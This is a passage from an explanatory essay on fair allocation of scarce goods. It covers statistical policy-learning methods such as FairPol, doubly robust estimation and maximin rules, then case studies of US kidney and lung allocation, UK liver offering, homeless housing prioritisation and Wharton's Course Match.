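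Inverse weighting divides each recorded outcome by the chance of the decision that person got. A treated person had a 0.2 chance of treatment, so she counts as five people. The estimated value of treating everyone is (9 + 7)/0.2 = 80, divided by the ten people, or 8. The untreated outcomes add up to 32, so the estimated value of treating nobody is 32/0.8 = 40, divided by ten, or 4. In the hospital, the same method gives 7 for treating everyone and 5 for treating nobody, a difference that matches the true benefit of 2.

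Inverse weighting is sensitive to who happened to be treated. If a third person had also been treated, with an outcome of 8, the formula would put the value of treating everyone at 12, higher than any outcome in the records. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, which brings the estimate back to 8. The problem is worst for people whom past decision makers rarely treated. If a group's chance of treatment was 0.02, each treated member counts fifty times.

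The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. It starts with the outcome model's prediction and adds the model's average error on the recorded outcomes, weighted as in inverse weighting. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 7 for anyone who gets the treatment. Its errors on the two treated people are 2 and 0, so the correction is 2/0.2 divided by ten, or 1, and the estimate is 8. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 8, but the analyst thinks the chance of treatment was 0.25. Inverse weighting alone would give 6.4. The doubly robust estimate is still 8, because the model's errors of 1 and −1 cancel out. The method works if either the model or the treatment chances are right.

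### Why leaving out sex or race is not enough

Removing sex or race from the data may not stop a rule from discriminating, because other characteristics, such as past earnings, may be closely related to the one removed.

Chen and colleagues tested how leaving out a group characteristic affects several methods that ignore fairness. They measured disparity by comparing the share of each group that gets each treatment, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In data on 5,735 critically ill patients, leaving out whether patients had private insurance raised the disparity for two methods, from 0.046 to 0.072 and from 0.099 to 0.108. In a large stroke trial, leaving out whether patients came from richer or poorer countries lowered one method's disparity from 0.224 to 0.076. Omitting the characteristic can therefore reduce disparity, but a planner can't rely on it to do so.

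Bearth and colleagues instead adjust the other characteristics, replacing each person's value with the value at the same rank in the whole population. For example, a woman whose past earnings are at the 33rd percentile among women gets the earnings at the 33rd percentile of everyone. They then learn a short decision tree from the adjusted data.

This approach was tried on records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. The outcome was how many of the following 31 months each person worked, and the groups were Swiss and foreign men and women. The last column of the table shows how closely a person's group predicts their programme, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

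| Rule | Expected months in work | Link between group and programme |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted characteristics | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

Requiring fairness makes outcomes only slightly worse here, mainly because targeting barely improves them. The best tree beats sending everyone to a computer course by about one day of work. The exercise also ignores scarcity. The trees in the table send at least 80 percent of people to computer courses, while caseworkers sent 1.4 percent.

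A drawback of adjusting by rank is that a man and a woman with the same earnings may get different programmes because of their sex. This happens because Bearth and colleagues convert the tree's cutoffs back to the original scale to apply it to real people, which gives a different cutoff for each group.

### FairPol

Frauen and colleagues built a method called FairPol, which uses neural networks and works in two steps.

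1. One network turns a person's characteristics, other than the sensitive one, into a short list of numbers. A second network tries to predict the person's outcome from this list, and a third tries to predict their sex or other sensitive attribute. The first network learns to help the second and confuse the third, so the list should keep what matters for the outcome and hide the attribute.
2. Another network learns a policy that sees only this list. It maximises the estimated value of the policy, with a term for fairness.

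For what they call envy-freeness, which really means similar group averages, Frauen and colleagues maximise

*V*(π) − λ max |*V*ₛ(π) − *V*ₛ′(π)|,

where *V*(π) is the policy's estimated value and λ determines how heavily a gap between the group averages counts. For max-min fairness, they maximise the smallest *V*ₛ(π).

FairPol was first tested on 3,000 simulated loan applicants. One characteristic, such as income, was related to sex, and the outcome was the lender's profit. The table gives results with the outcome-model estimator.

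| Policy | Overall value | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without fairness limits | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| FairPol, hiding sex only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| FairPol, with a penalty on the gap | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| FairPol, with max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When the policy cannot use sex, group 0 loses almost all its value, because the rule that suits the larger group doesn't suit group 0. Max-min fairness restores group 0's value but halves group 1's. Frauen and colleagues write that the max-min policy does better for the worse-off group than the unrestricted policy, but their figures are 0.73 for the max-min policy and 0.74 for the unrestricted one. This fits their Lemma 1, since supply is unlimited here and the unrestricted policy may use sex. Max-min fairness therefore mostly makes up for the loss caused by not letting the policy use sex.

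The estimator also matters for the penalty. Group 0's value was only 0.32 with inverse weighting and 0.34 with the doubly robust method, instead of 0.61.

Another test used data on 24,646 people from Oregon, which in 2008 held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The outcome was how much people paid for their own medical care. On a scale where higher is better, the unrestricted policy scored 0.101 for men and 0.165 for women. Hiding sex lowered these values to 0.093 and 0.160. Max-min fairness raised the men's value back to 0.100, a gain smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.011. Penalizing the gap between men and women changed neither group's value.

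Both fairness terms also partly reversed the effect of the first step. The correlation between sex and the policy's recommendations fell from 0.129 without fairness limits to 0.015 after hiding sex, but rose to 0.057 with max-min fairness and 0.067 with the penalty. The list of numbers probably still contained information about sex that the second step could use.

Chen and colleagues' method, FairITR, learns outcomes and fairness together and can handle more than two treatments. It trains networks against each other, which can be unstable, so it also penalises covariance between the sensitive attribute and the policy network's output. In the stroke trial, which compared four combinations of aspirin and heparin, FairITR's disparity was 0.037, compared with 0.058 for an adapted FairPol. Under both policies, about 38 percent of patients were alive and independent six months later, at least as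 many as under the methods that ignore fairness.

### Finding the fairest efficient policy

To find the fairest efficient policy, Viviano and Bradic describe the efficient policies by a set of constraints. Comparing these policies directly would mean finding the best policies for each of the infinitely many ways to weight the two groups' gains, and there are often many best policies for a single weighting.

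1. They estimate each group's gain from any policy with the doubly robust method.
2. They choose about √*n* evenly spaced weights, where *n* is the number of people in the data. With 335 people, this is about 18 weights.
3. For each weight, they find the largest weighted sum of gains that any allowed policy achieves.
4. They keep every policy that comes close to this largest sum for at least one weight. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and it allows for errors in the estimates.
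5. Among the remaining policies, they choose the one with the least unfairness.

A computer can do the last two steps together by solving a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records whether the policy treats each person. Another set acts as switches, one for each weight. If a switch is on, the policy must come close to the largest sum for that weight, and at least one switch must be on. Standard software can solve such problems, though large ones may take a long time.

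The chosen policy's unfairness exceeds the lowest possible among efficient policies by an amount that shrinks like 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data, so halving this excess takes four times as many people. Viviano and Bradic prove that no method can improve on this rate when unfairness is the gap between groups' chances of treatment and the policy may not use the sensitive attribute. Their measure of envy, which is based on how women would do with men's characteristics and treatment, can require more data because it depends on predicting women's outcomes for characteristics that few women may have.

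Researchers applied a method for learning fair allocation rules to data on 335 finalists for a North American programme that trains student entrepreneurs. About 26 percent were women, and the rule could select at most 150 people. The outcome measured was whether the student worked in the start-up after the programme ended.

| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total, may use sex | 0.376 | 0.272 |
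| Largest total, may not use sex | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| Fairest efficient policy, by envy | 0.376 | 0.272 |
| Fairest efficient policy, by gap in chances of selection | 0.433 | 0.208 |

Both women and men do worse under the policy in the third row, which has a fairness constraint, than under the policy in the first row. This supports Viviano and Bradic's argument that such constraints can harm everyone. Minimising envy leads to the same result as maximising the total, because there are few efficient policies when each person is either selected or not. Minimising the gap in chances gives women's gains a weight of 0.92, compared with 0.27 when each person counts equally, and men lose more than women gain.

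The sample is small, however. With about 87 women, the difference between 0.376 and 0.433 amounts to five of them.

Later work extends these methods. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* adapts Viviano and Bradic's guarantees to environmental policies, where an intervention at one site affects the health of people elsewhere. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes a 2025 method by Terschuur that can maximise welfare measures that account for inequality, including inequality of opportunity.

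### Better predictions or more places?

A planner who wants to help the worst-off has to find them first. She can improve her predictions or examine more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two.

In one model, outcomes follow a bell curve, and a planner screens the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Suppose she wants to find the worst-off 20 percent, can screen 20 percent of the population, and has predictions that explain a quarter of the variation in outcomes (an *R*² of 0.25). She finds about 44 percent of the people she is looking for. If she doubles her capacity to 40 percent, she finds 69 percent. If she instead raises *R*² to 0.45, she finds 54 percent.

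Extra capacity finds more people than an equal increase in *R*² under most ordinary conditions. Better predictions matter more when *R*² is close to zero and screening is almost random, or when *R*² is close to one and capacity just matches the number of people in need. But the two improvements may cost very different amounts. In the example, extra capacity finds about 2.4 times as many additional people, so it is the better investment only if it costs less than about 2.4 times as much.

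Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested a predictive model on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15 percent of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted over a year. The model had an *R*² of 0.15, which is typical of social predictions. Screening a quarter of jobseekers found 56 percent of those at high risk. To find 75 percent, an office would have to screen roughly 40 percent of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share at risk. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer high-risk people than the full model.

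One assumption is that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. This is more plausible for an interview than for a scarce treatment, where each mistake uses up a place.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, asked whether a planner needs predictions about individuals, since she could instead give the money to the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods and let local staff distribute it. Their example used eight school districts around Los Angeles, with household income as the measure of welfare. When predictions took up 20 percent of the budget and local staff could identify the best-off 30 percent of students, giving money to the poorest districts produced a larger total gain than choosing individual students. In a poor district nearly everyone benefits, so choosing among students adds little. In Utah, where districts are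 much more alike, individual predictions did better.

The result concerns the total gain, not the worst-off. If the money goes to whole districts, a poor student in a rich district gets nothing, while an equally poor student in a poor district gets help. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the comparison to planners whose data is limited, including by rules that protect people's privacy.

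Waiting for better predictions can also backfire. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) models a planner who collects more observations while she waits. Her predictions about each individual improve, but her ranking of people can get worse, and so can her ability to help them. This is more likely when inequality is high.

### How learned rules fail

#### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

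Suppose the hospital's records don't show how ill each patient was. Half of all patients got the treatment, so the analyst gives every record the same weight and estimates an average outcome of 5.2 if everyone is treated and 6.8 if nobody is. The learned policy then withholds a treatment that helps everyone. More records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, and adding a fairness term doesn't correct the error.

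The Oregon study may have this problem. The lottery was random, but the treatment in Frauen and colleagues' analysis was signing up for Medicaid, which people chose to do. The analysis adjusts for six characteristics, including sex, age and past emergency visits, but people may also have signed up because they expected to need care.

Bearth and colleagues faced a similar problem, because people with good prospects often find work before a caseworker assigns them to a programme. Comparing participants with everyone else would therefore make the programmes look worse than they are. They gave each non-participant an imaginary start date and kept only those still unemployed on that date.

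A planner can't prove from the records alone that they include all the important reasons for past decisions. The planner can look for signs that some are missing by comparing treated and untreated people on something the treatment couldn't have affected, such as their health the year before. The best check is a small randomised trial.

#### Small groups

When groups are small, the lowest estimated average may be mostly noise. Suppose ten groups each have a true average of 5, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.9 on average. A max-min planner would mistake that group for one in serious need and move treatments to it, although all ten groups are equally well off.

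Frauen and colleagues' error bound for max-min fairness is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that group is 5 percent of the population, the bound is at least 20 times as large as the one for the overall average. Dividing people into finer groups protects more of them in principle but makes the estimates less reliable.

A planner can test a maximin rule by splitting the past data in half and estimating each group's average in each half. If a different group comes out worst each time, the rule is responding to noise. She can then merge similar groups or pull small groups' estimates toward the overall average.

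#### Outcomes that poorly reflect benefit

The policies learned from the Oregon data were meant to lower what people pay for care. But someone who stays home because she can't afford a doctor pays nothing, just like someone who is healthy. Insurance might help her more than anyone, yet it would not lower her costs. FairPol's max-min policy recommends Medicaid slightly less often for people with few or no past emergency visits, and some of them may have stayed away because they couldn't afford care.

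Other outcomes have similar gaps. Counting months in work leaves out pay and working conditions, and in the student programme, a graduate who turned down the start-up for a better job counts as a failure. For max-min fairness, a poor measure can also change who counts as worst-off. A planner can test for this by relearning the policy with a different outcome, such as people's own reports of their health, and checking whether the same people get the treatment.

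#### Preferences nobody measured

The classical envy test depends on people's preferences, but administrative records usually show only what people received and what happened next. A researcher who uses outcomes instead has to assume that everyone prefers whatever a model predicts is best for them. This assumption is probably wrong if many people decline the treatment a policy offers.

A planner who divides goods repeatedly can learn recipients' preferences from one round to the next. *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations* (Bhattacharya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner who distributes goods over many rounds, for example to food banks, and can ask only one recipient per round how useful their share was. She keeps a range of plausible values for each recipient and good. Each round, she chooses the division that would be max-min fair if every value were at the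 top of its range, then asks the recipient whose share could be worth the least to them, according to these ranges.

Simpler methods can get stuck testing the wrong goods. For example, a planner looking for the second best of three goods might always test the one whose range of plausible values has the second-highest upper end. She may then alternate between the best and the worst good and never test the second best. With Bhattacharya and colleagues' method, the average shortfall per round from the best possible division shrinks toward zero. The same is true of a version of the method that aims to minimize the largest envy.

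The max-min version still needs everyone's answers to be on a common scale, and recipients could exaggerate their need. Both versions also need many rounds, so they suit weekly food deliveries better than a treatment that each patient gets at most once.

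## What happened when real authorities divided scarce goods by such rules?

Authorities that ration organs or housing have seldom adopted max-min fairness or the envy test in a pure form. Most rank people by need, expected benefit, or a mixture of the two. Of the five systems below, only the course market at the Wharton School builds on the envy test. In three of the five, the main dispute has been about how to measure need, benefit or preferences. For kidneys, people have argued about both the measure and the principle, and for lungs, about how much weight to give each goal.

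| What is scarce | Who comes first | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys, United States | Mostly those who have waited longest | Whether expected years of life should count, and how to measure kidney function |
| Lungs, United States | Those with the highest score on five weighted goals | How much distance should count |
| Livers, United Kingdom | Those who gain most survival time within five years | The five-year limit |
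| Housing for homeless people, United States | The most vulnerable | How to measure vulnerability |
| Courses, Wharton School | Nobody, since students get nearly equal budgets | Mistakes in the values students report |

### Kidneys

Nearly 100,000 people in the United States are on the waiting list for a kidney, and more than a dozen of them die each day, according to a government statement reproduced in Roth's *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge* (2026). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors. It ranks candidates by points, and in the 2000s policy makers considered giving points for the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant.

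In *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013), Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, who had defined the price of fairness two years earlier, proposed a method for setting such points. The planner chooses what may earn points, such as time on dialysis, and sets fairness limits, such as a minimum share of kidneys for older patients. The method then calculates the points.

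1. From past records of patients and kidneys, a computer finds the matching that gains the most years of life within the limits.
2. It works out a price for each limit, which is the number of years the planner would get back by relaxing that limit by one kidney.
3. It adjusts each patient's expected gain by these prices, then fits the points formula that comes closest to the adjusted gains.

Suppose there are 100 kidneys, a younger patient gains 10 years of life from one and an older patient gains 5, and the planner reserves 40 kidneys for older patients. The total gain falls from 1,000 years to 800. Reserving one fewer kidney would add 5 years, so adding a 5-year bonus to each older patient's gain makes the two groups equal. In real data, gains vary within each group, so the bonus mostly helps the older patients who gain most.

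Farias and colleagues applied the method to a points system that US policy makers had recently proposed. They kept its form, criteria and fairness limits, and found weights that increased the extra years of life by 8 percent in the policy makers' own simulator. The proposed weights therefore gave up years of life without being any fairer by the proposal's own limits. Relaxing some of the limits raised the gain by as much as 30 percent. These results come from simulations and depend on how well the models predict each patient's survival.

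Critics objected that ranking patients mainly by life-years discriminates against older people, who have fewer years to gain, and the network did not adopt such a ranking. Under the rule that took effect in December 2014, the 20 percent of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20 percent of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time largely decides who gets the other kidneys, with extra points for patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys.

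Even a queue, which looks like the least controversial rule available, requires someone to decide when each person's wait began. Patients who are not on dialysis start accumulating waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (a healthy adult scores around 100). A formula in wide use until recently raised the estimate by about 16 percent for Black patients, so a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was recorded at 20.9 and did not yet start accumulating time. In 2023 the network began requiring hospitals to restore such patients' lost time. The medical news site ConsultantLive reports on a 2026 study of this policy, in which transplants rose among Black candidates without falling among others. A doctor it quotes says getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

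Nobody in that episode disputed that people who have waited longer should go first.

### Lungs

According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 new candidates joined the US waiting list for lungs in 2024, and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from dead donors. Nearly 1,000 people were still waiting.

Older organ allocation rules sorted candidates into classes, partly by whether they were within a fixed distance of the donor. A patient just outside that distance could rank below healthier people just inside it. OPTN's board approved a replacement for all organs in December 2018, according to its *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. The replacement, called continuous distribution, removes the boundaries and combines all the relevant factors in a single score. Lungs moved to it first, in 2023. The weights below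 come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

| Part of the score | What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | High expected survival over five years with one | 25 | 23.6 |
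| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Most of the principles in this history appear in the table. Points for people likely to die soon favor the worst-off, and points for long survival after surgery favor the greatest total benefit. The biology points make up for bad luck, much as Dworkin's insurance would. Former donors get points for what they gave. But no goal has absolute priority, because enough points on one can always outweigh a deficit on another. The system is therefore closer to the priority view than to maximin.

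The score is also unusually open, since anyone can look up how it weighs a year of risk against a year of survival. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and Bertsimas) describes the partnership between the network and operations researchers at MIT that helped design such policies, and stresses how many conflicting value judgements it had to reconcile. For kidneys, HRSA describes a 2022 exercise that asked members of the public to compare two considerations at a time and say which mattered more, all else being equal.

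Early results are good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of lung allocation, reports that transplants have increased and deaths on the waiting list have fallen since the change, but that gaps remain for patients with blood group O or many antibodies.

#### The fight over five points

Organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the ranked list, for instance to place an organ before it deteriorates. Officials call this allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found that the practice had become more common with lungs and that the rise coincided with continuous distribution. In November the network's board voted to give placement efficiency five more points and reduce the other factors' points in proportion. The change took effect in May 2026 through an emergency procedure.

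Two candidates at the same distance from the donor keep their old order, since all their other points shrink alike. What has changed is the rate at which distance trades against illness. The largest possible advantage in distance used to equal 40 percent of the whole waiting-list scale, and it now equals 64 percent. Suppose Ann has 48 points for everything except distance and 2 for distance, while Ben has 42 and 7. Ann used to win by 50 to 49. If distance points simply grew by half, Ben would now win by about 50.2 to 48.3. (HRSA also replaced the scale that converts miles into points, so actual cases will differ.)

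The network's own lung committee opposed the change unanimously. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cited modelling that pointed to more deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hardest to match. It also argued that the problem of lungs going out of sequence had largely resolved itself. Several public comments cite a 2026 study in *CHEST* by Valapour and colleagues, which found that hard-to-match patients on the West Coast and at some rural centres already had far fewer suitable donors within reach.

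HRSA's stated aims are shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, and it concedes that the change will not end the skipping. None of these aims is a health outcome. They could still save lives if fewer lungs went to waste or if the ranking were applied more faithfully, but modelling would have to show this, and critics complain that the board acted without it. Evidence from kidneys gives further reason to doubt the change. HRSA (2024) had already observed in August 2024 that a growing share of kidneys was being allocated out of sequence, and the new score could not have caused this because kidneys had not moved to continuous distribution.

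Public comments closed on July 3, 2026. According to HRSA, the new weights stay in force while the proposal goes through the formal process. The Lung Transplant Foundation says the board has not yet decided whether to make them permanent.

The dispute has also delayed continuous distribution for the other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency ordered a pause in new continuous distribution policies because of its review of out-of-sequence allocation. But in an earlier memo, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025), the head of HRSA's transplant branch, wrote that the main reason was that the network had too little money for everything it had to do. Before work resumed, he wanted a plan for fixing the problem in lungs and another for monitoring the next organ. The kidney committee began work in 2020 and had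 two rounds of modelling done by 2023, but it has yet to publish a proposal.

#### Why a region might refuse to share

Disputes over distance are also disputes between regions. Okada models this conflict using waiting lists in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026). When regions pool their lists, fewer organs go to waste, because an organ with no suitable patient nearby may have one elsewhere, so every region could gain. But a utilitarian planner who treats all patients alike tends to send so many organs out of the regions with plenty that patients there end up worse off than before pooling, which gives those regions a reason to leave.

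The Federal Aviation Administration faced the same problem with the airlines. Okada's solution resembles the bonus for older kidney patients. The planner adjusts each region's priority just enough that no region loses by taking part, and maximizes the total within that limit. This standard is weaker than envy-freeness or maximin because it protects whatever each region had at the start, including any unfair advantage.

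### Livers in the United Kingdom

Until 2018 the National Health Service offered most donor livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients, largely by need. On March 20, 2018, a national scheme began offering livers to named patients according to a transplant benefit score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme covers livers from donors who die by brain death, while livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres.

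*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the score works. One statistical model predicts how long a patient would survive on the list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. A planner using only the first model would give the liver to the patient closest to death, or, using only the second, to the patient who would do best afterwards. The benefit score combines the two predictions and the patient with the largest difference between them gets the offer, which is the utilitarian rule with time alive as the utility.

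After the change, fewer people died on the waiting list in the short term, and death rates evened out across age groups. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that more livers also went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. When they modelled the score for patients seen at the transplant unit in Edinburgh, younger people received lower priority than older people whose livers were equally diseased.

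Although the rule is meant to maximise years of life, it favors older patients because the score counts only the first five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, a benefit of 1.1 years. A 62-year-old, who is less able to withstand the illness, would live 2.5 years without and 4.2 with, a benefit of 1.7, and so gets the liver. But if the transplant would give the younger patient 25 more years in all and the older one 9, the same rule with a long enough horizon would favor the younger patient.

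Defenders of the five-year limit can argue that longer predictions are unreliable, and that counting whole lifetimes would put older patients last in every queue, as critics of the American kidney proposal feared. Both arguments are reasonable, but choosing the limit is in effect a moral decision about age, made inside a statistical model where a patient is unlikely to find it. The American lung score, by contrast, openly gives children about 19 of its 100 points, so anyone who thinks that is too many can object.

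The liver scheme also shows that comparing groups may settle little. A planner who wanted equal group averages would aim for equal death rates across ages, but the young would still have a complaint. A 30-year-old who dies waiting has lived half as long as a 60-year-old who does, so a max-min planner who compared whole lives would put the younger patient first. NHS Blood and Transplant agreed before the launch to update the score's estimates as data came in. Those updates make the predictions more accurate but do not change the five-year window.

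### Housing for homeless people

American cities offer homeless households several kinds of help, from a night in a shelter to a permanent subsidised home, but never have enough of the better kinds. Federal guidance from 2016 tells local services to offer permanent supportive housing first to people with the longest histories of homelessness and the most severe needs. Of these cases, this openly stated rule is the closest to maximin.

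Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler asked in 2019 what would happen if a city assigned homeless services by predicted results instead. They used records from one metropolitan area to estimate each household's chance of returning to homelessness after each kind of help. They then reassigned households to minimize the predicted number of returns, keeping the number of places of each kind fixed. The predicted number fell substantially, but a significant fraction of households had a higher predicted chance of returning than with the help they had actually received.

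This is hard to avoid when the number of places is fixed, because giving one household a better place leaves another with a worse one. For example, if there is one home for two households, one gets the home and the other goes to a shelter.

| | Chance of returning, with the home | Chance of returning, with the shelter | Benefit of the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
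| Household 2 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

Federal guidance favors household 2, which is in more danger whether or not it gets the home. Kube and colleagues' method gives the home to household 1, which lowers the expected number of returns to homelessness from 1.2 to 1. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024) cites their result as a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions.

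Fairness limits don't remove the conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), which uses the same kind of records, shows that equalising how much groups improve on a baseline conflicts with equalising how far they fall short of their best possible result. Suppose the city holds a lottery between the two households for the home. For both to gain the same amount over the shelter, household 1 must have a 25 percent chance of winning. For both to fall equally short of what the home would have done for them, it must have a 75 percent chance.

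Later work has tried to bring such rules closer to how services operate. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) sorts people into queues, decides which kinds of housing each queue may draw on, and serves each queue in order of arrival, a procedure a caseworker can explain to a client. The optimisation limits waiting times and differences between groups. On US records, the learned rule kept waits as short as a simple first-come queue did, while the estimated rate of leaving homelessness rose by 7 percent for Black people and 15 percent for people under 17. These estimates come from past decisions and may be unreliable, and no authority has yet used the rule to house or refuse anyone.

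#### Who counts as vulnerable?

Many cities scored homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asks about health, drug use, violence and other risks. A 2019 analysis of several communities found that it gave people of colour lower scores than white people, and so less priority for housing. One suggested reason is that people are less willing to disclose such risks to an interviewer they don't trust. The questionnaire's developer began to withdraw it soon afterwards. Critics objected to its failure to identify the most vulnerable people, not to the rule of housing them first.

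Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire in 2020 with a model that uses the county's own records. It predicts whether a person who stays unhoused will enter a psychiatric hospital, go to jail, or make four or more emergency visits within a year. This spares people painful interviews, but the model measures contact with institutions, so it may underestimate the risk to someone who avoids hospitals or recently moved from another county. Because the model predicts harm rather than the benefit of housing, the county still allocates housing by need and has only automated how it measures need.

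*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports interviews with 13 policymakers in Los Angeles. They welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool if its designers took care and people kept the final say, but they disagreed about what its goal should be.

### Courses at the Wharton School

The Wharton School has about 1,700 business students and up to 350 courses each semester, and the popular courses have too few seats. Students used to bid points for seats in an auction. A student who misjudged the bidding could end up with a poor schedule and many leftover points, which were worthless afterwards. In 2013 the school replaced the auction with Course Match, a version of the equal-income market.

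Students report a value for each course, and may add or subtract value for particular pairs. The computer gives everyone a budget of play money and searches for prices at which each student can have the best schedule she can afford without overfilling the rooms. Such prices may not exist if budgets are exactly equal. If Ann and Ben each have 100 tokens and both want the last seat in a course more than anything else, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can. If Ann has 101 tokens instead, only she can afford the seat at a price of 100.5.

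Ben may now envy Ann, but removing one course from her schedule would end his envy. Suppose she takes five courses that together cost more than his 100 tokens. The most expensive costs at least 20, so the other four cost at most 81. Ben could have bought those four and chose something else, so he doesn't prefer them to his own schedule. The allocation is therefore envy-free up to one good, whatever the students' tastes. Prices may still not fill every course exactly, but Budish proved that the error stays small. With 50 courses and five per student, the square root of the sum of the squared errors is at most about 11 seats, however many students there are.

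Before the switch, Budish and Judd Kessler ran an experiment in which 132 Wharton students used both the new market and the old auction. The market did better on efficiency and fairness. After two semesters of full use, Budish and three colleagues reported large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness in student surveys. The experiment is stronger evidence than the surveys, which compare different classes of students in different years, so some of the gain may reflect novelty or a better choice of courses.

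The system's weak point was that students made mistakes in reporting their values. These mistakes did real harm to the results, but the market still beat the auction.

In 2023 Budish and others published a much faster way to find the prices, and a version now in use leaves no clearing error on real course data. The extra speed let them test for cheating. They found that students could sometimes gain by fairly simple misreports, so they changed how the system sets budgets to make this much harder. Ermis Soumalias and colleagues worked on the honest mistakes students make when reporting their values. Their system asks each student ten times to choose between two schedules, then uses the answers to correct the reported values. In simulations based on real data, this raised the average student's utility by 7 to 11 percent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 percent, while keeping everyone's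 budget nearly the same.
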